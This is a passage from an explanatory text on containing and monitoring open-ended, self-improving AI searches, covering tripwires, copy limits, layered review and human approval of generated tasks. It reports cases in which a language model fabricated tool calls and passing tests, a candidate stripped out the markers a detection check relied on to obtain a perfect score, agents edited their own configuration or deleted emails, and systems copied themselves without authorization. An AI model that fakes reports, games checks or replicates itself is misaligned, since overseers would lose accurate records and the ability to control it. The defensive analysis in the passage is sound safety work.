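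The tasks still varied a lot. To save computation on a long run, Faldor and colleagues skipped the robot's training for 200 iterations and assumed it would succeed at every task. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, buttons and levers. In one of the shorter runs with real training, the system trained a separate network for each task, learning 16 tasks and failing at 6.

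Using PyBullet limited the search to environments that it can simulate. Faldor and colleagues want a system that could eventually create any possible learning environment, from logic problems to building a computer inside Minecraft. They write that such a system could "simply be allowed to generate any code", including code that downloads, installs or modifies other simulators.

Letting the search download simulators conflicts with default-deny permissions, but less than it first appears. Faldor and colleagues argue that the search can be fully general because Python is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation given enough time and memory. A sealed computer running Python could therefore, in principle, build a new simulator from scratch. They mention this option too, but downloading a simulator takes far less work. An operator could avoid some of the extra work by installing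 several simulators before the run, though the search would then be limited to those simulators and whatever the candidates could build within their computing budget.

It is unknown how much the restriction limited OMNI-EPIC, because Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked the archive or the preference for interesting tasks, but not with a version that had more simulators. They also describe using a single simulator as a first step toward a more general system, so this is an example of researchers using a narrow channel for reasons other than safety.

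### Limiting how much a candidate can change

Permissions on a candidate's actions don't limit how much it can differ from its parent. Sheth and colleagues propose complexity or novelty budgets, which would cap the rate or size of change between successive products. They argue that people find complex products harder to check, and that failures can compound over a long run. Complexity is a property of a single candidate, such as its program length, and novelty is how much a candidate differs from others.

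Let $d(x,y)$ be the difference between two candidates $x$ and $y$. A simple novelty budget would require

$$d(\text{parent},\text{child}) \le \delta$$

for some fixed $\delta$. This slows change without limiting the total. If going directly from one candidate to another is never longer than going through a third, then a descendant $n$ generations later can be as far as $n\delta$ from where its lineage started. With $\delta = 0.05$, twenty small steps can add up to a distance of 1.

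Sheth and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, which they compare to safe exploration in reinforcement learning (a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards). Candidates would have to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of behavior that people already know to be safe. If $S$ is the set of safe examples, every candidate $x$ must satisfy

$$\min_{s \in S} d(x,s) \le \epsilon$$

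This rule does limit the total change, but it confines the search to a fixed region, which makes the search less open-ended. The operator could enlarge the region by adding to $S$ each candidate that passes a safety test. The region could then spread as far as the search does, and the rule would be only as reliable as the test.

Both rules depend on how the operator measures $d$. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk where no formal measure exists, but they do not specify a single measure. The number of changed lines of code is the easiest to compute, but it can be badly misleading. Renaming a variable throughout a long program counts as a much larger change than deleting the one line that enforces a time limit.

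An embedding might do better. It is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. OMNI-EPIC uses embeddings to find past tasks that resemble a new one. Faldor and colleagues also used them to measure how varied the system's tasks were. They reduced each embedding to two numbers, divided the resulting map into a grid and counted the squares that contained at least one task. Over three runs of each version, the full system filled significantly more squares than the versions without the archive or without the preference for interesting tasks. This supports using embeddings to compare how widely searches spread.

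This evidence is weaker support for using embeddings as a safety limit, because similar texts can call for opposite behavior. In the same paper, one task rewards the robot for kicking a ball into a moving target, and another has it steer the ball around the target and penalizes contact. The simulated world is identical in both tasks, so their embeddings would probably be similar.

Comparing behavior comes closer to what the operator cares about. The operator could run the parent and the child in the same $n$ situations and calculate the share in which they act differently:

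$$d_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{\text{parent}}(x_i) \neq a_{\text{child}}(x_i)\right]$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the action in situation $x_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. If parent and child differ in 12 of 200 situations, the distance is 0.06. This measure uses more computing time, and the child has to run in a sandbox before anyone can decide whether it is too different to accept. A child that differs only in situations outside the test gets a distance of zero. Requiring candidates to pass on several measures would catch more of the dangerous changes but also reject more harmless inventions. Sheth and colleagues offer these budgets as research directions and have not tested them.

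### Breeders and ecosystems

Copying needs its own limits because even if each copy stays within its permissions, the whole population can use up the available memory or repeat the same rare mistake many times.

Reproduction is central to a 2026 *PNAS* article by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, which defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment, so the systems that spread and persist may not be ones that anyone wanted.

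Tierra counts as an ecosystem because its programs control their own reproduction, even though Ray confined them to a virtual computer. An experimenter can therefore study an ecosystem inside a sandbox.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. The philosopher Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the three researchers think systems like it are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. He disagrees because people chose the programming benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and because no agent copies itself outside the experiment. He is right about the system as published, but this control comes from the experiment's design, and a later design could remove it. If agents could edit their own evaluator, as *Hyperagents* proposes for future work, people would still start the run but would no longer fully decide what reproduces.

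They also disagree about what happens when anyone can copy and modify a published model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this looks more like ecology than farming, because many users and competitors influence what spreads. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, much as thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that users' different aims make a single dangerous type less likely. This is a good argument against calling the process blind, but it is less reassuring about containment, because nobody in such a group can cap the total number of copies or recall them all.

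Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behavior, which limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a candidate does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000, at random. A test of 200 tasks has a 98% chance of missing this. If 1,000 copies then perform 100 tasks each, the expected number of harmful acts is ten, compared with 0.1 if only 10 copies are allowed. The limit gives people more time to discover the fault before it does much damage, though it doesn't make the candidate any safer.

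### Who makes the copies

The *PNAS* article recommends controlling replication directly. As reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve any action by which an AI system deploys itself or installs itself on a computer. Developers would also have to record and review the origin of adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behavior) and merges (several models combined into one), both of which can pass traits to later systems. These are proposals, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes involved, describes the article as a Perspective, a format for argument and synthesis.

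Operators cannot rely on AI systems being unable to copy themselves. The Brighter Side of News reported that, according to the *PNAS* article, known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization.

Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to recognize a system that could evolve before deciding what controls it needs. They would check for five properties:

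- The system can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark or the market.
- The system can act on its surroundings, for example through a shell, a browser or a cloud account.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has persistent changes, variation and selection, and its agents can use a shell inside the sandbox. But software that the agents cannot edit chooses the parents and starts each new candidate. In a search like this, an operator can therefore refuse candidates the power to start copies with very little effect on the search. The same rule would ruin an experiment like Tierra, where self-copying is the object of study.

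Limiting the amount of copying might suit such experiments better, and it need not reduce variety. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes a simulated grid whose cells copy themselves. In some runs, a numerical budget affects how often cells inherit from others. In one run with a budget, the population stayed sparse, cells kept dying and being reborn, and separate lineages survived. In a run without one, the cells filled the grid and settled into stable colonies that shared the same genetic code. This contrast comes from two of 24 runs, and the experiment measured diversity, not containment.

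### A single place to reproduce

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) proposes a physical version of this control for robots that reproduce and evolve in the real world. Software writes the plan for a new robot by altering one parent's plan or mixing two, and a facility then has to build the robot. No 3D printer could make a complete working robot at the time, so industrial arms would assemble printed parts with ready-made processors, batteries, sensors and motors.

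Eiben and colleagues suggest making such facilities the only place where robots can reproduce. Staff could count the robots, limit how many the facility builds each day and test each one before releasing it. They could also halt evolution by shutting the facility down. One danger Eiben and colleagues describe is a population that grows until it uses up local space, energy or raw materials. They compare this to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is much of a threat.

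Eiben and colleagues consider it very unlikely but conceivable that robots would find another way to reproduce. Designers could try to give the robots no desire to reproduce independently, but evolution can change that trait, so people would have to check it in every new robot. As a further barrier, Eiben and colleagues suggest making the robots depend on an ingredient whose supply people control. Researchers in Cambridge and Bristol have built facilities that produce robots from genetic plans with at least partial automation, so the basic arrangement exists, but the daily limit, the tests before release and the shutdown switch are still proposals.

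A program can copy a file in seconds, and the copy can run on any suitable computer. Software therefore lacks the natural bottleneck that a factory places on the production of physical machines. The operator has to create one by giving only one program in the run permission to start new candidates.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can do little without calls to an outside language model. If the operator cancels the password for that model, every copy of an agent that depends on it loses most of its abilities, even outside the sandbox, unless it can get access to another model. This protection disappears if the model is stored inside the sandbox, because an agent that can read the model's files may be able to copy them along with itself.

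## Monitoring and tripwires

An operator who can cap the number of copies or cancel a password still has to notice that something is wrong. Monitoring means recording what happens in a run and checking the records, during the run or afterwards. A tripwire automates one of those checks.

### What a run can record

| Record | Typical contents | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Commands, opened files, attempted connections | Why the candidate acted |
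| Tool calls | The tool, its input and its result | Work done without a tool |
| Code changes | Lines added to or removed from the parent's code | How the new code behaves |
| Scores | The result on each task | Whether the candidate solved the task as intended |
| Resource use | Processor time, memory, calls to a language model | What the computation was for |
| Lineage | Parent, time of creation, model version, random seed | Influences from outside the lineage |

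The last gap matters in *Hyperagents* because a candidate can read the whole archive while it rewrites itself, so it can use ideas from candidates that are not its ancestors.

These records are only as reliable as the program that writes them. An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind the agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool, especially when its input was very long. In one case it had run no tests but wrote that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and that the bug was fixed, and it explained what each test verified.

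The team ran the search for 150 iterations to see whether it would produce agents without this fault. The agents' code added markers to the log whenever it made a real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. The evaluator scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks, and only agents that invented nothing could score in the upper half of the scale.

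Candidate 114 got a perfect 2.0 without solving the problem. Its code had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find. The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and reports that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

Software outside the candidate should write any log that the operator depends on. The relay that forwards language-model calls and the system that runs the container can both do this. Candidates may also keep their own records. In *Hyperagents*, some wrote programs to track scores across generations, which helped the search. But a later candidate could edit those programs, so they are a poor basis for oversight.

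### Tracing a fault to its source

The lineage of candidate 114 contained only two code changes, so the team could find the one responsible. That change replaced the markers with a tidier format, and a code comment described it as using "structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know how the detector worked could easily have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

In a longer lineage, an investigator can use binary search to find the change that introduced a fault, provided the fault persists once it has appeared. The investigator tests the candidate halfway along the lineage, keeps the half in which the fault began, and repeats. This finds one change among 64 in six tests, because $2^6 = 64$. It works less well if the fault appears only occasionally or results from two changes together.

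The investigator also has to check the faulty candidate's descendants, because any of them may have inherited the problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench, candidate 24 introduced a better way of editing files, and many later improvements built on it. A hidden fault in that candidate could have spread just as widely.

*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a fault that shows which records are most useful. On the paper-acceptance task, a candidate from generation 64 predicted acceptance for 53% of the papers, and 61% of its predictions were correct. By generation 66, predicted acceptances had risen to 94% and accuracy had fallen to 52%. In notes kept during the run, the candidates blamed the changes in generation 65, including instructions to be "critical yet fair", for making the model too lenient. This is plausible, but the published notes don't describe a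 test that changed only those instructions.

If these figures come from 100 papers, the number used in the full evaluation for this task, a nine-point drop in accuracy could easily be chance, but a 41-point rise in acceptances could not. Monitoring the mix of answers can therefore detect some faults before they are clear from the score. Some candidates wrote such a check themselves. In one case, it flagged a version that accepted 99% of papers and was right about 49% of the time, and accuracy rose to 63% after the correction. This is a published example of an automatic alarm with a measured result, though the alarm was meant to improve performance, not safety.

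### Why the record may not be enough

Sheth and colleagues still expect open-ended runs to be hard to trace and reproduce. The runs have no stated objective to explain each step, and small early differences compound. To recreate a particular moment, an investigator would need the same internal states and the same feedback from a changing environment.

The usual way to find a cause, changing one thing and comparing the results, works poorly in evolutionary experiments because the change also affects which candidates become parents.

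A complete log solves part of this problem, but it records only what happened in the run, not what would have happened without a particular change. To investigate that, one could use the forking experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues propose for measuring predictability, restarting several copies from just before the suspect change, half with it and half without. If the fault appeared in nearly all the copies with the change and almost none of the others, the change would very likely be the cause. This could take a lot of time and compute when a single run takes weeks.

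An exact rerun of the *Hyperagents* experiments may be impossible because they depend on closed language models, which providers can change and whose answers vary from one call to the next. Others can still use the public logs to inspect what happened.

Self-rewriting candidates can also do work that the lineage doesn't record. Zhang and colleagues note that a candidate could run its own evolutionary search within a single iteration. The archive would then gain one new candidate but have no record of the versions discarded along the way. Each candidate can make any number of model calls before a time limit, so the number of iterations is a poor measure of computation. To detect a nested search, an operator has to log model calls and running programs within each iteration.

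### The parts of a tripwire

A tripwire consists of a quantity to watch, a threshold, and a response when the quantity reaches it. "Watch for suspicious behavior" is not a tripwire, because it doesn't specify what to measure or when to act. The examples below, with illustrative numbers, would suit the imaginary run described earlier, in which a language model writes obstacle courses for a simulated robot.

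| Kind | Quantity watched | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Attempts to write to the evaluator's folder | 1 | Pause the run |
| Decoy | Attempts to use a fake password | 1 | Pause the run |
| Sudden jump | Model calls for one course, compared with the recent average | 5 times | Hold the course for review |
| Fixed safety test | Fall in the pass rate since the start of the lineage | 5 points | Hold the candidate for review |
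| Novelty | The monitor's error in predicting a candidate's behavior | Higher than 99% of its errors on the examples used to build it | Ask a person to look |

**Forbidden actions** are the easiest tripwires to define. Default-deny permissions already produce a log of refused actions. Most of these will be harmless, like the attempt to download a water simulator, and only a few kinds should trigger an alarm.

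Sheth and colleagues describe a report about OpenClaw, a software agent that can act on a user's files and accounts. The agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behavior for two weeks. A tripwire on that file could have raised an alarm on the first night. But in a self-rewriting search, candidates are supposed to edit their own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's markers were in a file that agents could legitimately change, so the team would have had to move them to a protected file for such a tripwire to work.

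**Decoys** are resources that no legitimate candidate would use, such as a password that opens nothing or a file of invented test answers. Security engineers use them in ordinary computer networks. Decoys let the operator detect misbehavior without having to define normal behavior. But a candidate that searches every file for a particular word will open the decoy file too, so trying to use the password is much better evidence of misbehavior than opening the file that contains it. Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor *Hyperagents* lists decoys among its safeguards.

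**Sudden jumps** in score can expose a candidate that has found a flaw in the evaluator. Candidate 114 reached 2.0 after two changes, while the next best candidate, which had not gamed the test, scored 1.67. The threshold has to allow for chance, especially when a test has few tasks. For a candidate whose true success rate is $p$, the typical random error in its score on $n$ tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

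With a true rate of 30%, three standard errors is 43 percentage points on a 10-task test and 19 points on a 50-task test. A larger jump is probably real, but it may have a harmless cause. The first agent in *Hyperagents* scored zero on predicting acceptances because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so correcting the format alone could have raised the score sharply. The purpose of a search is also to find breakthroughs, so an alarm that stopped the run at each one would defeat that purpose.

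**Falling results on fixed safety tests** matter because later candidates may fail tests that earlier ones passed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make web-browsing and embodied agents less safe. Comparing each candidate with the start of its lineage catches gradual declines that a comparison with its parent can miss. For example, if the pass rate falls by one point per generation, a tripwire that allows a five-point fall from parent to child will never fire, even after the rate has fallen twenty points over twenty generations. Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous safety evaluation for open-ended systems, but report no experiment with it.

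**Novelty alarms** indicate that a candidate may be outside the range the monitor was built for. The candidate may still be safe, but the monitor's assessment of it is less reliable. In an open-ended run, these alarms are likely to become more frequent unless the monitor keeps learning. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of alarms without improving the monitor. Updating the monitor could help, but a monitor that evolves along with the search needs its own checks.

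### False alarms and layered monitoring

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidates are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The expected numbers of alarms are

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ real}, \qquad 9{,}990 \times 0.01 = 99.9 \text{ false}$$

The detector raises about 109 alarms, of which fewer than 10 are real. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss alarms without checking them carefully. If misses are independent, there is also about a 40% chance that at least one harmful candidate gets through, and it may then become a parent.

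Catching more harmful candidates would barely improve this ratio. Even a detector that caught all 10 would raise about 100 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

The size of the run also matters. At the same 1% rate, an 80-iteration Darwin Gödel Machine run would produce less than one false alarm on average, and one person could read every code change anyway. A million-iteration search, like the FunSearch example, would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

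Sheth and colleagues propose screening large numbers of candidates in layers. An inexpensive monitor checks every candidate and passes the doubtful ones to a more capable or expensive reviewer, which could be a person, a stronger model or a longer test. Suppose this reviewer recognizes 90% of the harmful candidates and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Of the monitor's 109 alarms, about 8.6 real ones and 5 false ones remain. If each review takes half an hour, the reviewer spends about 55 hours instead of the 5,000 needed to examine every candidate.

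The second layer misses about one of the harmful candidates that the first caught. Adding reviewers in sequence reduces false alarms but can only increase misses, so the first screen has to be sensitive. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on flagged candidates as on others. This may be wrong if both layers use the same language model and share its blind spots, or if selection favors candidates that happen to pass the first screen.

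The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* already use stages to decide which candidates get more performance testing. This suggests that layered monitoring is practical, but those stages don't test for harm, and Sheth and colleagues report no measurements of how well layers would detect it.

### Blocking an event without removing its cause

Monitoring can stop a harmful act without removing its cause. This problem is central to Chen and colleagues' survey of 683 papers on or related to self-evolving agents, which store experience and use it to change their later behavior. Many of these agents are not open-ended, but a search with an archive faces the same problem.

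Chen and colleagues track the ability of a stored item to affect an agent's later behavior, which they call reusable influence. Text from a web page might enter an agent's memory, then its plan, and finally a command to a tool. At each step, the text can last longer, apply more widely or gain more authority. It may be harmless as a note and become dangerous only when the agent treats it as an instruction. The researchers therefore distinguish permission to store something from permission to act on it, and want investigators to identify the exact step at which its role changed.

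Their framework has five parts: where the influence is stored, what operation changes it, which safety property fails, where the failure becomes visible, and how people respond. A tripwire often acts only where the failure becomes visible. For example, a sandbox might block a candidate's attempt to reach an outside computer but leave the instruction to do so in a memory file that its descendants inherit. The log would record a successful block, even though the next generation would try again.

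According to the survey, common measures, such as how often a defense blocks an attack immediately, cannot show whether the underlying cause was repaired or only a single event was stopped. One successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but showing that a system has recovered requires checking every relevant place where the influence could become active again. The survey also finds that research has concentrated on controlling what enters an agent's memory, controlling what the agent retrieves and acts on, and containing failures locally. There is little evidence about repairing descendants or testing a system after it resumes adapting.

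In an open-ended run, an alarm should start a search through the archive for candidates that inherited the suspect code or memory. The investigator then has to keep testing their descendants once the run continues. The operator should also record rejected changes and the reasons for rejecting them. Chen and colleagues argue that records of selection can reveal whether many individually reasonable choices are adding up to a dangerous drift.

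### Stopping an agent on its stated thoughts

An alarm is more useful before an action than after it. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) tested an early way to do this. They trained agents to put their plans into words and halted any agent whose plan was forbidden.

The agents operated in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with colored balls, keys, boxes and doors. Each agent could observe only the 7-by-7 area in front of it and followed written missions such as "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key". One part of the agent wrote a thought at every step, and another part took that thought as input and chose an action.

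The agents learned by imitation. BabyAI includes a hand-coded program that can solve any of its missions, and Hu and Clune translated that program's internal plans into short sentences, such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million examples with matching thoughts and actions. They added some noise to make the data more realistic. Training minimized the sum, over all steps, of

$$-\alpha \log \pi_{\text{think}}(h_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{act}}(a_t \mid m, o_{\le t}, h_t)$$

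Here $m$ is the mission, $o$ is what the agent sees, $h$ is a thought and $a$ is an action. The first term penalizes thoughts that differ from the example, the second penalizes wrong actions, and $\alpha$, set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count. The agent uses its current thought $h_t$ to choose an action, so the thought is more than a commentary added afterwards.

Across five independent runs, the agents almost always announced non-movement actions before taking them, even on missions much harder than those in training. Hu and Clune then tested three rules, none of which required retraining: no touching red items, no picking up balls, and no picking up the object that the mission asked for. The system halted the agent whenever its thoughts revealed a plan to break the rule, which prevented almost all violations in all three tests. The third result is the most impressive because the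 agents had been trained to do what the rule prohibited.

Reading the thoughts also helped Hu and Clune find a mistake in their training method. Some early agents repeated the same wrong plan until time ran out. They had always received correct thoughts during training, so they had never practiced recovering from a wrong one. Hu and Clune fixed the problem by gradually replacing the supplied thoughts with the agents' own.

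Hu and Clune tested a tripwire and measured the results, but under very favorable conditions. The agents' thoughts were short, came from a fixed set of rules and matched their actions almost perfectly. The agents learned from examples instead of emerging from an open-ended search, and nothing rewarded them for concealing a plan. The published results give the share of attempts that included a forbidden act, but not how often the system halted an agent unnecessarily. Hu and Clune caution against treating the method as a complete safety solution.

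Researchers have found that language models' written reasoning can omit things that influenced their answers. A model's account can also mislead a monitor less deliberately, as in a 2026 case that Sheth and colleagues describe. An OpenClaw agent had an instruction to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the stored text and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. A monitor looking for a stated intention to disobey would probably have found none, because the instruction was no longer in the text the model was using.

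The other case is a mistake in the notes from *Hyperagents*. According to one note, the generation 64 candidate predicted acceptance for 53% of papers, but another note gives 53% as its rejection rate. The other figures in the notes fit the first version. The error is small, but an investigator who relied on the second note would have misunderstood how the candidate behaved.

Stated reasoning is therefore useful as a lead and sometimes as an early warning, but the absence of worrying reasoning is weak evidence of safety. Sheth and colleagues still list readable reasoning as a direction for research. Operators who use stated reasoning should compare it with externally recorded actions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine team had to check whether reported tool calls had happened.

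### Understanding architectures that nobody designed

Another approach is to examine a candidate's internal workings directly. Interpretability researchers do this for neural networks by finding, for example, which inputs activate particular neurons or which neurons contributed to a decision. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that these methods often require manual analysis and suit particular architectures (the arrangements of parts in a network).

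An open-ended search might invent an architecture with its own components and ways of learning. Researchers would then have to identify the components before they could study what each one did. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to neuroscience, where researchers have still not reverse-engineered the human brain. Even a moderately complex invention could take an enormous amount of work to understand, and the search could produce another before the analysis was finished.

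They therefore want methods that could analyze unfamiliar architectures automatically. That need remains unmet, partly because it is hard to turn "understand this network" into a goal a computer can optimize. As a more immediate step, they suggest applying existing methods to agents from current open-ended searches and seeing where the methods fail. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues still present interpretability for open-ended systems as a research direction.

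The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* avoid the hardest version of this problem because they keep their language models fixed. Their candidates differ in Python code, which a person can read, although it may become too long or complicated to follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes that future versions also rewrite the scripts that train the underlying model. A code log would then show the changes to the training script, but an investigator would need interpretability methods to find out what the new model had learned.

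## Human approval of generated tasks

A person can review a generated task and reject it before any agent trains on it, whereas monitoring and interpretability deal with agents that have already learned something. The task is a natural point of control because what an agent practices largely determines what it can do. POET's walkers, for instance, learned to cross gaps and stumps because their courses contained them.

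Human approval of tasks is a weaker control over a language model, which has many skills before the search begins. Refusing every task about breaking into computers would keep the model from practicing, but it wouldn't erase what the model learned from its original training data.

### How OMNI chooses and writes tasks

An open-ended search can easily waste time on tasks that an agent can learn but that are uninteresting, such as arranging silverware in slightly new ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding tasks that are both learnable and interesting.

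OMNI measures learnability by testing the agent at intervals and comparing its recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average. A large gap means the agent is improving or forgetting, so the task gets more training time. Interestingness is harder to define, so OMNI uses a language model to judge it, which the researchers call a model of interestingness. The language model has presumably learned from human writing what people find new and worthwhile.

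In the first version of OMNI, the model only chose tasks from a fixed list. For Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, the list had 15 interesting tasks, 90 repetitive ones such as "collect 5 wood" and 1,023 that the agent always failed. GPT-3 labeled tasks as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplied the weight of the boring ones by 0.001. Over ten runs, agents learned a median of 82 tasks, compared with 55 with selection by learnability alone and 4 with random selection.

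Another version wrote its own tasks for a robot in a simulated kitchen. Each cycle had four steps:

1. GPT-4 received the robot's possible actions, the objects in the kitchen, the tasks the robot did well and the tasks it had tried but could not do yet.
2. GPT-4 suggested three new tasks. One published set consists of slicing a potato with a knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.
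3. GPT-4 translated each task into code that checks for success. For picking up the knife, the knife must first be visible and then be in the robot's grip.
4. The new tasks joined the pool, and the learnability measure determined how often the robot practiced each one.

A person could approve, edit or refuse a task between steps 3 and 4. The code for a task is only a line or two, so reviewing it would be quick. A person could also edit the input to step 1. Removing the knife from the list of objects, for example, would discourage a whole family of tasks.

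### OMNI-EPIC, step by step

OMNI-EPIC also writes the simulated world and the reward, so a reviewer has more to read.

| Step | What the system does | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find examples | Picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the most similar ones, both learned and failed | Remove tasks that should not inspire others |
| 2. Propose | Describes a new task in words | Refuse or reword it |
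| 3. Write code | Writes the world, the reward, the conditions that end an attempt and a success check | Edit the reward or the world |
| 4. Check interest | Compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds little | Approve or refuse the finished task |
| 5. Train | Continues training a network that has learned a similar task | Choose a different starting network |
| 6. Test | Runs the success check | Watch a recording of the robot |
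| 7. Revise or store | Rewrites a failed task and tries again, up to a limit, then stores the task as learned or failed | Approve each revision and decide what enters the archive |

The best time for approval is between steps 4 and 5, when the code is complete and the system has discarded the dull tasks, but training has not started. Each revision needs its own approval, because step 7 can change the reward or the world. For example, after a robot failed to cross terrain with obstacles, OMNI-EPIC wrote an easier course with fewer of them. Another revision might make a task easier by removing a penalty for collisions. The operator should also keep refused tasks out of the archive. Step 1 uses failed tasks as examples, so a refused task stored among them could lead to others like it.

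Reviewers also need to read a task's code, because the description can be quite different from what the code rewards. In one task that Faldor and colleagues published in full, a robot has to put 15 pieces of debris from a construction site into the correct bins without hitting two moving vehicles. In the code, the robot gets credit for "picking up" a piece as soon as it touches the piece, and a piece counts as placed once it touches the bin, which is a solid block. The robot loses 1 point for each time step it is in contact with a vehicle, but earns 10 points for placing a piece and 100 for finishing. The success check ignores collisions, so a robot could hit the vehicles repeatedly and still pass. No robot trained on this task, because it came from the long run that skipped training.

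Faldor and colleagues also compared their automatic success checks with the judgments of 50 people, and the two agreed 72.7% of the time. Reviewers should therefore be cautious about relying on the archive's record of what robots have learned.

### Interesting tasks can be dangerous

A model of interestingness does not filter tasks for safety. In the kitchen experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for tasks that were learnable, "novel, diverse and at least worth learning", and not already on its lists. A harmful task can meet all these conditions. Learning to switch off a monitoring program, for example, would be new, useful and probably challenging.

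OMNI only needs to make boring tasks rare, because a boring task just wastes some computation. A safety filter would have to set a dangerous task's weight to zero, because a task whose weight was multiplied by 0.001, as OMNI does with boring tasks, would still come up about once in 100,000 draws from a pool with 100 other tasks at full weight.

In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest using human feedback to update the model of interestingness, much as companies use human ratings to train chatbots. They also suggest feedback from another AI, which might reduce the chance of selecting dangerous tasks. They report no test of either idea and say researchers still need to find out how well such methods would work. They expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a search optimizes against it, so they propose collecting new human ratings as often as necessary.

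Agents in Crafter did almost as well with GPT-3's labels as with the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. This is mildly encouraging for AI feedback, because it shows that a language model can apply at least some human distinctions. However, recognizing a dangerous task is much harder than recognizing that collecting five pieces of wood resembles collecting one.

### Four ways to organize approval

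Suppose a search generates 2,000 tasks a day, 0.5% of them are harmful, and a person needs three minutes to read each one. A task like the construction-site one, whose description and code run to more than a hundred lines, would probably take longer.

Approving every task would take 100 hours each day. This would require 13 people reading for eight hours without a break, or about 18 people working 40-hour weeks if the search also runs on weekends. Each person would read 160 tasks in a full day and find fewer than one harmful task on average, so it would be hard to stay attentive.

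Approving categories takes much less time than approving each task. A person could read ten examples from each of 40 categories in 20 hours, and the system would then admit any task in an approved category. Tasks that fit no category would go to a person. This method depends on sorting tasks correctly, and a side experiment with OMNI suggests that sorting by wording is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a program that grouped tasks by their embeddings. The program worked about as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were simple repeats, but significantly worse when they included combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". For safety, the more serious error would be admitting a harmful variation that looks like an approved task, such as kicking a ball at a person instead of a goal.

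Auditing a random sample of 200 tasks takes ten hours. The chance that the sample includes at least one harmful task is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{200} \approx 0.63$$

An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. The true rate could still be about 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is 30 harmful tasks a day. A sample would need about 600 tasks, which would take 30 hours to read, to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. Repeated audits are more informative. Over five days, daily samples of 200 have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one harmful task. But an audit mainly estimates how often the generator produces harmful tasks. It stops only the harmful tasks in the sample, on average one in ten.

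The last arrangement applies layered monitoring to tasks, and a model screens them first. If the model refers 90% of the harmful tasks and 5% of the harmless ones to human reviewers, the reviewers receive about 109 tasks a day.

| Arrangement | Hours of reading per day | Harmful tasks that reach training, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every task | 100 | 0 |
| Approve categories | 5, if 5% of tasks fit no category | Depends on how many fall into approved categories |
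| Audit 200 at random | 10 | 9 |
| Model refers doubtful tasks | 5.4 | 1 |

The figures in the table apply only if people recognize every harmful task they read. If they recognize only 80%, two of the ten harmful tasks get through full review and 2.8 get through referral.

Referral looks the most efficient only because of the accuracy assumed for the model. People could check that accuracy by auditing tasks the model did not refer, but this is slow. If about one in 1,890 of those tasks is harmful and people read 100 a day, they would find a harmful one about every 19 days. Adding some tasks known to be harmful and counting how many the model refers would give an answer sooner.

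No results from an open-ended search support any of these arrangements. Neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC includes a step where a person approves a task. Sheth and colleagues recommend letting people filter what passes to later iterations, but they list this as a research direction and note that people can't evaluate large numbers of complex products.

### Models that write their own training problems

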